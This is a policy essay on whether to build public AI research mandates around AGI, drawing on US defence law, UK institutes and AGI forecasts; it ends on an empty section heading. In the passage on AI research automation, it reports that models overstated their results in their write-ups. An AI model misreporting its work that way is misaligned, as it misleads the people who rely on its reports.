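# Whether to Mandate Public AI Research Institutions Around General Intelligence When Timelines Are Uncertain

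## What a mandate is and what general intelligence means in one

A public AI body is an institute, laboratory, research programme or testing unit that works on artificial intelligence and gets most of its money from government, whether it does the research itself or funds others to do it. Every such body has a mandate, which is the law, charter, grant condition or ministerial letter that sets out what the body is for and what it may do. At least one recent mandate, in American defence law, names artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual work. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or what form it will take, but officials who draft mandates still have to decide whether to build them around it.

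### What a mandate does

Public institutions receive money and staff to carry out their mandates. The mission of Britain's AI Security Institute is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". For that work, it reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and access to leading models before their developers deploy them.

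Access of that last kind is unusual in public research. A cancer institute can buy its microscopes, but an institute that wants to examine an unreleased AI model needs the developer's consent, or a government that can obtain it. Governments sometimes set the terms of access themselves. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order requesting a month's access to advanced models before publication; an earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

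Funders also later judge the body against its mandate, and good science may not be enough to meet it. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which funds the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science, commissioned an independent midterm review of whether the institute was making the contribution expected of a national body. In 2026, the panel credited the institute with "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but found its strategic alignment and value for money not yet satisfactory, according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. By the end of November, a review had found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

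### The legal forms

A statute is the most formal kind of mandate. In December 2025 the US Congress enacted Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law on defence policy. AGORA, an online archive of AI law, reproduces the text as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The section ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior defence officials by 1 April 2026. The committee must plan for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Its authority ends on 31 December 2027. Although it is a planning committee rather than a research institute, it is a clear example of legislators writing AGI into a public duty.

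Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that Congress attached no dedicated staff or budget to that duty. As of 30 June 2026, they could find no public sign that the committee existed. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce the committee, so the lack of public signs is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

A charter is a founding document that fixes a body's lasting purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, has something close to one. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes, under "Mission and scope", a state-backed organisation for advanced AI safety, meant to examine and test new types of AI and do fundamental research on keeping people safe. As a policy paper, it lacks a charter's legal force.

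Funders can also write a mandate into the conditions of a grant. *Fundamental AI Research Lab (Grant)*, a call for bids from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, offers one new laboratory up to £40 million over six years. It also offers 2 million hours a year on graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models. The laboratory must pursue novel fundamental research and must not duplicate what the leading companies already emphasise. EPSRC starts with a smaller training grant and an 18-month research grant, to which it contributes up to £6 million. It releases the bulk of the money, up to £32 million, only if the laboratory passes a review. The government can also put its own computing priorities, such as a national crisis, ahead of the laboratory's work.

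The lightest form of mandate is a letter from a minister. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's science and technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Turing Institute asking it to make defence and national security its core. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that he also suggested new leadership and made further government investment depend on "delivery of the vision" in the letter. The institute had started in 2015 with a remit for data science and added AI two years later, so this was its third purpose in a decade. It has since dropped 78 projects. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* attributes this to the letter, which probably overstates Kyle's influence, since the BBC also notes that in April, three months before he wrote, the institute's chief scientist was already planning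 to carry forward only 22 of 104 projects.

### Defining the terms

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives a workable definition of general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. It also compares several other definitions. OpenAI requires a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which arguably includes physical labour. The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts whom some 30 governments nominated, describes a common usage that covers all or almost all cognitive tasks but excludes manual work. Google DeepMind prefers a scale of levels to a single threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult, using a psychological theory that divides human cognition into measurable abilities.

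The definitions differ largely because the people who propose them care about different consequences. Those worried about runaway progress look for the point when AI does AI research better than people, because AI could then speed up its own improvement. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, emphasizes science more broadly, and biology above all. Economists of automation focus on ordinary office work, including the parts nobody has written down, and a stricter definition also requires robots that can do physical jobs. Negele and colleagues think AI could plausibly pass these milestones in roughly that order. If so, people could agree on everything the machines can do and still argue for years about whether AGI exists. A mandate that told a body to begin work "when AGI arrives" would have several start dates, depending on who read it.

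In Section 1535, Congress defined "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so readers have to rely on common usage, which the legal publication Lawfare gives as AI that could automate most of the job functions that now require human thinking. The section also refers to "general purpose" AI, a term that is much less demanding in European usage. There, a model can be general-purpose because it performs a wide range of tasks competently, even if it doesn't come near human ability at most of them.

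Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Negele and colleagues find its definitions even thinner than those of AGI. American official documents now use the word in another sense. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence", in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order's definition, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), refers to the existing legal definition of AI, which is broad enough to include a spam filter: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set.

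The order applies to non-statutory documents, so "Super Intelligence" in an American grant call or official letter may now just mean AI, while the statutes keep the older term. The Department of Energy has already announced research awards using the new term. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

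Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. In 2020 it included OpenAI's GPT-3, which had trouble multiplying three-digit numbers. As newer models surpass older ones, the subject of a frontier AI mandate changes every few months without anyone amending the text. AGI, by contrast, refers to a level of ability that stays fixed once someone has defined it.

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches some stated level. Two forecasters might both give AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2040, but one might give it a 10 per cent chance by 2030 while the other sees almost no chance before 2035. They would advise a government differently about how soon to start. Negele and colleagues, working from literature up to November 2025, gave 2030 to 2040 as a plausible window and did not rule out an earlier date.

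### Four kinds of general-intelligence mandate

"Mandated around general intelligence" can describe four quite different jobs.

Under the most ambitious mandate, a government would pay a laboratory to build AGI or to do the science that leads to it. Advocates often invoke the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that produced the atomic bomb. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that the comparison met with scepticism at a September 2025 meeting of about 80 officials and experts. EPSRC's planned laboratory has a related but more modest purpose. The funder wants research that could "shape the trajectory of AI model development", but it sets no AGI target and lets the laboratory choose its topics.

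A body can instead study the risks, as the AI Security Institute does. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways safeguards fail and develop remedies. The institute's mission refers to "advanced AI" rather than AGI, so it can do this work without deciding whether AGI is close.

Watching for AGI's arrival is closer to intelligence analysis, and its product is a warning. Section 1535 assigns this task to the Pentagon committee, which must analyse how current models are likely to develop and which other technologies might lead to AGI, including new chip designs and neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain). The committee must also assess whether US adversaries are pursuing AGI.

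Another job is to prepare the state to act on the warning. The same Pentagon committee must write a policy for adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including ways for people to override them. Negele and colleagues want the President of the European Commission to order an AGI preparedness report. It would cover how Europe could share in the economic gains without losing its independence, how its institutions and societies could cope with rapid change, and what it could do for international stability. The Federation of American Scientists lists war games, contingency plans and a hub for coordination across government as options for the US government.

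One body may hold more than one of these jobs, as the Pentagon committee does, but the jobs differ in what they require and how they can fail. A laboratory building AGI has to compete with the richest technology companies for chips and researchers, and it fails if it doesn't produce AGI. A team that watches for AGI needs analysts and good access, and it fails if the government is taken by surprise. Risk researchers fail when their tests miss a dangerous ability. Planners fail if the warning comes and no ministry knows how to respond. Arguments against a national AGI laboratory may therefore not apply to a small monitoring unit, and a good case for the unit does not justify the laboratory.

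### The dispute in brief

Those who favour an early start point to lead time, the years between the decision to found a body and the point at which it can do its job. It has to recruit people, obtain computing power and win developers' trust. If that takes longer than the time between clear signs of AGI and its arrival, a government that waits for certainty will be too late. Their second argument concerns precursor systems, the AI systems that come before general intelligence and may influence how engineers build it. Early choices in technology often constrain later ones because changing course becomes harder, a pattern called path dependence. On this view, the public can shape AGI most easily while its precursors are still being developed.

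Participants at a meeting convened by the Federation of American Scientists broadly agreed that uncertainty itself strengthens the case for planning early. The federation ran the event with money from the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, so they may not have been a fair sample of expert opinion.

Opponents answer that no government can pursue a goal that nobody can define, and that companies raising money on the promise of AGI have a strong incentive to exaggerate how near it is. Some critics consider the concept too incoherent or too distant to deserve sustained attention from policymakers now. Opponents also object to the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of the same money, people or computing power. That cost is harder to see when there is displacement, the share of a new body's staff or funds that comes from other public research.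 If an institute hires 40 researchers and 30 of them leave public universities to join it, public research has gained ten people.

Both camps can also appeal to option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Supporters say that founding a small body now preserves the option to expand quickly later. Critics say that leaving money uncommitted also keeps options open. A drafter can try to accommodate both by writing a review trigger into the mandate, which is an event or measurement that obliges the government to reconsider it. EPSRC's staged grant contains a simple trigger, though it depends on the calendar rather than on what AI systems turn out to be able to do.

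## Choosing what the mandate names, and the charge of overstatement

An official drafting a mandate must first choose its subject. In practice, the text can name general intelligence, superintelligence or "advanced AI", or it can list particular capabilities that staff can test for, such as breaking into a computer network. The choice determines which projects the institution can justify to an auditor and what would count as doing its job.

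| Wording | What the body can work on | What falls outside | How anyone could tell it had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | Systems that match people across most cognitive work, and the steps towards them | Narrow systems, even dangerous ones, and the everyday effects of current AI | Reviewers must first agree on whether general intelligence exists. Until then they can only grade forecasts and plans. |
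| Superintelligence, in its usual sense | Controlling or preventing systems far beyond human ability | Almost all present-day AI | No direct test before such a system exists |
| "Advanced AI" | Whatever is most capable at the time | Very little | The wording supplies no test, so the funder has to set targets elsewhere |
| Listed capabilities | Measuring the named abilities and preparing for them | Abilities nobody thought to list | Compare the body's tests and warnings with what models later do |

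American politicians have tried all four since July 2025, some of them only in bills.

### From "general intelligence" to "advanced AI"

The Pentagon planning committee that Congress created in Section 1535 started out with a narrower purpose. In *Senate Bill 2604*, Rounds (2025), a Republican senator from South Dakota, proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with five duties, all about AGI. The committee would have analysed the technologies leading to AGI, assessed US adversaries' progress towards it, studied its military uses, written a strategy for the Department of Defense to adopt it, and worked out how to counter an enemy who had it. The bill defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems for specific jobs.

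The version that became law, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), kept Rounds's deadlines and his full list of members, and added the quarterly meetings. But it renamed the body the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" and changed its subject to "advanced artificial intelligence capabilities". AGI remained mostly as an example. Three of the six duties mention it only after the word "including", two don't mention it at all, and only the study of technology trends still presents it as what the technology is heading toward.

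The duties became more cautious too. Rounds had wanted a strategy for adopting AGI and suggested financing it through means such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees. Congress dropped the financing ideas and ordered a strategy for "risk-informed adoption, governance, and oversight", with guardrails to keep appropriate human decision-making in place as far as practical. The committee must also work out how advanced AI would affect commanders and what money, staff and infrastructure the department would need. Its first duty, which is new, is to write a policy for systems more advanced than any in existence, and it can do this without deciding whether those systems count as AGI.

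The enacted wording is probably better for a planning body. Suppose a company built a system that could design dangerous pathogens but was useless at most office work. A committee member could reasonably have called it off topic under Rounds's text, because his definition set narrow systems aside, but it is on topic under the enacted text. The softer wording doesn't seem to have lost the committee support, either. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, counted the enacted provision among its *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

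The drawback is that readers can't be sure what the remaining terms mean. Congress dropped Rounds's definition of AGI but kept the term, and readers have defined it in different ways. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, a news report on the compromise text, used a definition from IBM under which AGI can match or exceed people "across any task". A system that could do nine in ten cognitive tasks would meet Rounds's definition but not IBM's.

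Specialists have trouble as well. Basumallik and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, twice paraphrase the statute's "general purpose artificial intelligence" as AGI. If they are right, the Pentagon must analyse the effects of putting AGI into its networks. If the phrase has its looser European meaning, a study of today's chatbots would satisfy the statute.

Congress required the committee to meet and to report, so it is easy to check whether the committee has complied but hard to check whether it has done any good. Basumallik and colleagues estimate that, depending on when it started, the committee may meet only three or four times before the report is due. Its principals are already busy, and they might hand the work to subordinates who would draft something that satisfies Congress and leave the harder disagreements for later. The committee continues for another 11 months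 after the report, with nothing further that it must deliver.

It is still unclear whether the committee has met. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to stress the committee's importance for competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He requested a staff briefing within 60 days, but the public record up to the end of June showed no committee meeting.

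The government has been more open about a separate White House task force on AI, which adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The day after the task force first met, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told CNBC that it had set up protocols, a risk study and several committees (Reuters, 2026, *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). The Pentagon committee's next public test is the January report, because the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part.

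### What "super intelligence" now covers

Executive Order 14434, which President Trump issued in September 2026 to rename AI "Super Intelligence", or "SI", is the clearest case of an ambitious name with no change of mandate. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the new name leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged. The order also takes its definition from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the main federal law on AI research, so federal law covers the same technologies as before.

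The term came from a social media poll, not a technical review. Stanciuc reports that Trump asked his followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. The order cites no other consultation. A White House fact sheet objects to the old name because it implies that the tools merely copy human thinking.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, has since retitled its AI web page *Super Intelligence*. There the foundation claims that it "has invested in super intelligence research since the early 1960s", describes "SI-driven discoveries" and "SI-powered discovery", and puts its investments at more than $700 million a year. But the programmes have kept their names. Researchers still apply to the National AI Research Institutes and can still use the National AI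 Research Resource Pilot. A link labelled "Find funding in SI" runs a search for "artificial intelligence".

Nothing on the page suggests that the foundation has changed what it funds, and other agencies have followed the same pattern. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary AI standards, has also announced that it is updating its communications. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in November. The department said that the office's mission had not changed and that existing programmes and calls for bids would continue.

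The legal definition of super intelligence (SI) that Trump requested from his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, could still have practical effects. It was due by 28 November, and there is no public sign that Kratsios met the deadline, although he could have sent the President a draft without publishing it. Wiley expects the proposal to build on a speech he gave to the UN Security Council in September, in which he promoted SI as a source of growth and scientific discovery and argued against new international governance structures. The firm lists laws that a new definition might reach, including the authorisations for research at NIST, the NSF and the Department of Energy. If Congress rewrote the definition in those laws, it could widen or narrow the purposes of several public funders at once. An American drafter who writes "super intelligence" into a mandate today therefore can't know what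 the term will mean in a year.

The executive order's definition of super intelligence covers even spam filters, but the older sense of the word is still in use. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw systems that equal or surpass people's mental abilities over a "broad range" of fields or tasks, along with any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The first test resembles what Rounds called AGI, and may even be easier to meet, since a "broad range" of tasks could be fewer than "most" of them.

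The bill, which is not law, would also create a cabinet-level agency with superintelligence in its mandate. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It would be hard to evaluate, because if ten years passed without a superintelligence, supporters could credit the agency and opponents could reply that there had never been anything to prevent. Its monitoring would be much easier to judge, because an outside expert could repeat the tests.

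### Listing capabilities

A mandate can avoid most of this by naming what worries the government. Harrigan (2026), a congressman from North Carolina, tried a version of this in June with *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. He proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon. The initiative's title keeps the contested term, but the definition is mostly a list. It defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including chemical, biological and nuclear applications, hacking, persuasion, research, autonomous operation and self-improvement.

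He would also have the department keep its own definitions of several tiers of AGI, emphasizing the abilities that matter most for national security. Within 180 days, it would have to give Congress measurable benchmarks for each of its duties. In later reports, it would have to explain each benchmark it had missed and how it planned to respond. This is much more than Congress demanded in Section 1535.

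One difficulty with lists is that somebody has to decide how many items are enough. Harrigan's wording doesn't settle whether a model that beats every human hacker but gives poor advice on biology is AGI. The tiers might help, since officials could attach a different response to each ability without deciding whether the model as a whole is AGI.

A test named in a mandate can also go out of date quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. No model had beaten even its small, weakly defended network until April 2026. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every completed run. The safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Even so, a statute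 that used the April test as its danger threshold would have been out of date within eight months. It makes more sense for the law to name the ability, such as breaking into defended networks, and let the body choose and replace the tests. Harrigan's tiers work roughly this way, since the department could revise them without a new act.

A mandate based on what is easiest to measure may target the wrong systems. In Section 1533 of the same defence act that created the futures committee, Congress ordered the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems, which it defined as those with at least 500 users a year in the department. It left out systems used solely for research, development or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that this definition arguably excludes the military's own frontier AI, because some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. Anyone can check a user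 count, but it is a poor measure of danger. The timetable is also slow, with the first assessments due in January 2028, while companies release new frontier models many times a year.

A list of abilities will omit any that its drafters failed to imagine. They can deal with this by giving the body a general power to investigate anything new at the frontier and using the list only to specify what the body must measure and report. The UK institute already has that kind of latitude because its mission refers to "advanced AI".

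### The charge of overstatement

Some critics think a government that puts AGI in a mandate has already accepted an inflated claim, however carefully it drafts the rest. Governments have accepted such claims before. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the European Union's Human Brain Project both delivered far less than promised.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make the most systematic version of the case in *Stop Treating ‘AGI’ as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. They were writing for researchers, not legislators, but the American texts illustrate the traps strikingly well.

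The "illusion of consensus" arises when people appear to share a goal because they use the same word. Congress could vote for a duty to plan for AGI without deciding whether AGI meant a system that can do most tasks or one that can do any task. "Supercharging bad science" is the worry that a vague target will worsen AI research, which already has trouble with loose concepts and poor tests. Rounds's definition would have had this problem, since it required only the "potential" to match people, and no experiment could show that a system lacked potential. "Generality debt" builds up when the promise of a machine that can do anything lets its backers put off deciding what it should do. A national laboratory ordered to build AGI could spend its whole first grant without saying whether it was working for hospitals, the army or the tax office.

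The other traps have more to do with who chooses the goal. "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a political choice as a technical one, much as Rounds assumed, in his strategy for "adoption", that the Pentagon should adopt AGI. In a "goal lottery", a goal wins through luck or incentives rather than merit. Trump's online poll comes close to a literal case, though it only picked a name. "Normalized exclusion" means that a narrow group sets the direction while other people and disciplines have no say. Every named member of the Section 1535 committee is a defence official. The defence secretary may add people from other parts of the department and from defence innovation centres, but no outside scientist has a guaranteed seat.

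A good definition would prevent much of the false consensus and some of the bad science. It wouldn't change who sits on the committee. But exclusion and political choices presented as technical ones have also occurred in space programmes and nuclear power, so they count against the way governments set large research goals in general. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing several specific goals at once and having a wider group of people choose them. A public body could follow that advice while studying the most capable models full time.

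Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, focuses more on how the promise keeps going. Ordinary product hype tends to end when the product ships and customers try it. "Deep hype" lasts much longer because it promises a transformed civilisation at no particular date. Stories about the future make a machine that doesn't exist seem desirable and urgent, and venture capital funds more work because of them. Uncertainty helps sustain the hype, since nobody can rule the outcome out. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks deep hype pushes democratic oversight aside and makes regulation look obsolete before anyone has tried it.

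This argument is awkward for people who want to build institutions early, because they also start from uncertainty. If "nobody knows when AGI will come" is always a reason to build now, then no evidence could count against building, and a finance ministry would be right to be suspicious. Advocates can best answer this by committing to predictions that can fail, with named abilities and dates. If they won't, the deep-hype diagnosis seems fair.

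The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argues in *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) that the promise of AGI serves the firms that sell it. The promise makes huge spending look justified by an enormous future return, although the companies have yet to show that the business will be profitable. It also makes objections to existing AI products seem petty, since almost any present harm looks small beside a machine that might cure disease or end scarcity. On this view, a government that writes AGI into a mandate lends public authority to the companies' marketing.

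The renaming of AI gives them a fresh example. According to Stanciuc, leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the document that Trump posted with his order. All six companies sell AI or the chips that run it, and the American government now calls that entire line of business super intelligence. Still, a firm's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. Drug companies profit when their drugs work, so governments test the drugs. AI Now's argument is a good reason not to let companies supply the definitions or the evidence, but it is a weaker reason for a government to have no body working on the question, because then the companies' account would be the only one available.

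*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) offers a rival picture of the future. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. In the authors' account, a technology changes society in stages: researchers invent methods, companies build products from them, people and organisations adopt the products, and institutions slowly reorganise around them. The later stages take decades, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. In a companion essay, *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they argue that no threshold of ability will suddenly bring about these effects.

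If that is right, a mandate centred on AGI directs officials to watch for the wrong event. They would do better to track where people use AI and how it fails, and to make hospitals, banks and power grids more resilient. Narayanan and Kapoor still favour public funding for research on AI's risks, and they treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. They object mainly to naming AGI, so a body with a mandate for "advanced AI", or for a list of abilities and failures, could do much of what they ask.

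### What the results of 2026 change

All these texts date from 2025, and AI has since done things that many people thought were far off. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

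Other successes had come in October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error.

These results badly weaken the objection that the capability is remote. In mathematics, at least, a minister can no longer defend the position that machines are nowhere near expert level in the hardest intellectual work and that a public body can wait. The results also weaken the part of the deep-hype argument that depends on companies never having to meet their promises, because they have now met some of them.

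Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, though. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can find out whether it has succeeded, and most work has no test so clear. Alpöge also guided the approach for much of the way. When Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a better way to train AI, they did far worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that one model achieved 15 per cent of the gain from a recent human method and the other 2 per cent, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method. Someone who read only the news from mathematics in November would have overestimated AI's general research ability.

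The complaint that the term is vague matters more now, because a law's choice of definition could decide whether current models qualify. That choice made little practical difference when every system was plainly far below human level. A lawyer could argue that current models meet Rounds's definition, because a system that proves the Riemann hypothesis surely has the "potential" to match people at most cognitive tasks. Epoch AI's results suggest that these models don't yet meet Harrigan's, which includes research and self-improvement, and they are far from meeting IBM's, which covers "any task".

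Companies still gain from talk of AGI. A famous proof is better advertising than a forecast, and more persuasive because it is correct. But the remedy has changed, because a government can ignore an empty claim, while a partly true one requires somebody to establish which part is true. The public has an interest in having someone other than the seller do this. The same suspicion should extend to public bodies. An institute whose budget grows whenever AGI looks closer has a reason to see AGI coming, so its funder needs to be able to check its work.

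The proofs also do not show whether a pound spent on an AGI mandate would do more good than a pound spent on auditing welfare algorithms or on ordinary computer science. Critics have this comparison in mind when they say that the goal crowds out others. Success in private laboratories could even count against creating a public laboratory, since the companies are evidently managing without one.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, mainly claim that society absorbs new abilities slowly. A proof does not test that claim, but a study of programmers tests it more directly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). This lag fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but it is less reassuring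 about security. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise itself around a new technology, while an attacker needs only one capable model and one badly defended hospital. A body that studies work and growth can therefore track how widely AI is adopted, but one that deals with cyberattacks or biological weapons has to track what AI can do.

On balance, the critics have a stronger case against the term AGI than against the work itself. A drafter can leave the term out and give the body advanced AI as its field. The mandate could name a handful of abilities that the body must test for and report on, and let it update the tests itself. If politicians insist on mentioning AGI, the text should define it and no duty should depend on its arrival. When Congress took AGI out of the title of Rounds's committee, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and second-ranking officer stayed on as co-chairs,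 and every deadline remained in place. The committee therefore kept its senior leadership without the term, though supporters might answer that AGI in a name wins attention from busy people, and perhaps it does.

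## Deciding when to start when the arrival date is uncertain

Once the government has chosen the mandate's subject, it has to decide when to start funding the institution. Published forecasts of AGI range from the next year or so to the second half of the century, and some of the best known have shifted by several years since early 2025, in both directions. Officials can decide without knowing which forecast is right, as long as they have a rough idea of how likely AGI is to arrive in the years when an early start would make a difference.

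### The forecasts an official would find

Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 documents to arrive at their window of 2030 to 2040, in a report published by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations in December 2025. They compared existing forecasts, then checked whether a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas was likely to stop progress before AI met their definition of AGI, and found no clear barrier. Developers had used most of the good text on the internet by late 2024, for instance, but they had also found a way to improve models by having them attempt hard problems many times and learn from the attempts that worked. Electricity looked like a tighter limit, though companies had enough data centres planned or partly built for about two more generations of models.

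They say AGI could plausibly arrive in the window, but they give no probability. They also take seriously the argument that AGI may need several conceptual breakthroughs, which could take much longer. The window gives a minister a reason to plan for AGI, but without a probability, a finance official can't use it in a budget calculation.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasting methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026 by RAND, the American policy research organisation. They define AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and report that prediction markets and models based on computing power put its arrival in the 2030s. They also cite a report by Negele and colleagues as an independent assessment with a similar conclusion. This overstates its independence, because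 Negele and two of his co-authors work at the RAND centre that produced the review, and both reports rely on many of the same surveys. An official should probably count the two reports as one piece of evidence.

The newest large survey of AI researchers in RAND's review, by Katja Grace and colleagues, came out in October 2025, but the researchers answered it in 2023. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, would arrive by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the median date was 2060. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116, down from 2164. The answers to these similar-sounding questions are 69 years apart, partly because full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines.

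The Forecasting Research Institute's newer expert panel published its first results in November 2025. A quarter of its experts gave at least an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 per cent or less. A year later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven. Few long-range forecasts about AI have been settled so clearly, and this one was settled 14 years before the deadline.

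Barnett (2020) wrote the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* for Metaculus, a public forecasting website that combines its users' answers into a single estimate. In early December 2026 the estimate, from about 1,900 forecasters, was 15 April 2030. According to a copy of the question on Manifold, another forecasting site, a system must meet several requirements to count, including passing a two-hour conversation test by text, image and audio with judges who are trying to catch it out. Negele and colleagues consider this definition fairly demanding because it also includes robotics, but Sarma and colleagues think it is less demanding than many others.

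The Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general intelligence was about 2070 in 2020 and April 2030 by early 2025. It then moved later, to October 2033, the figure on Barnett's page in mid-October 2025, before moving earlier again. A government that had tied the founding date of a public research institution to this forecast would have postponed the institution in 2025 and rushed to build it in 2026.

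The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, has revised its forecasts even more often. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the forecast forward again in April. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid 2028 for when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's timelines only slightly further.

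The largest recent change in forecasts came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By then, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline of the group, gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. They changed their forecasts after METR, which measures AI abilities, estimated that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other people shortening their timelines for the same reason, and many who remain sceptical.

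Negele and colleagues provide a 2023 baseline for measuring how far opinion has moved. That year Epoch AI pooled forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. The median was in the mid-2040s for forecasts based on people's judgement and between 2080 and 2090 for those based on formal models. The current Metaculus date is about 15 years earlier than the judgement-based median, but this is only a rough measure of the change, because some of the gap comes from the different definition and the different forecasters.

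### How far to trust them

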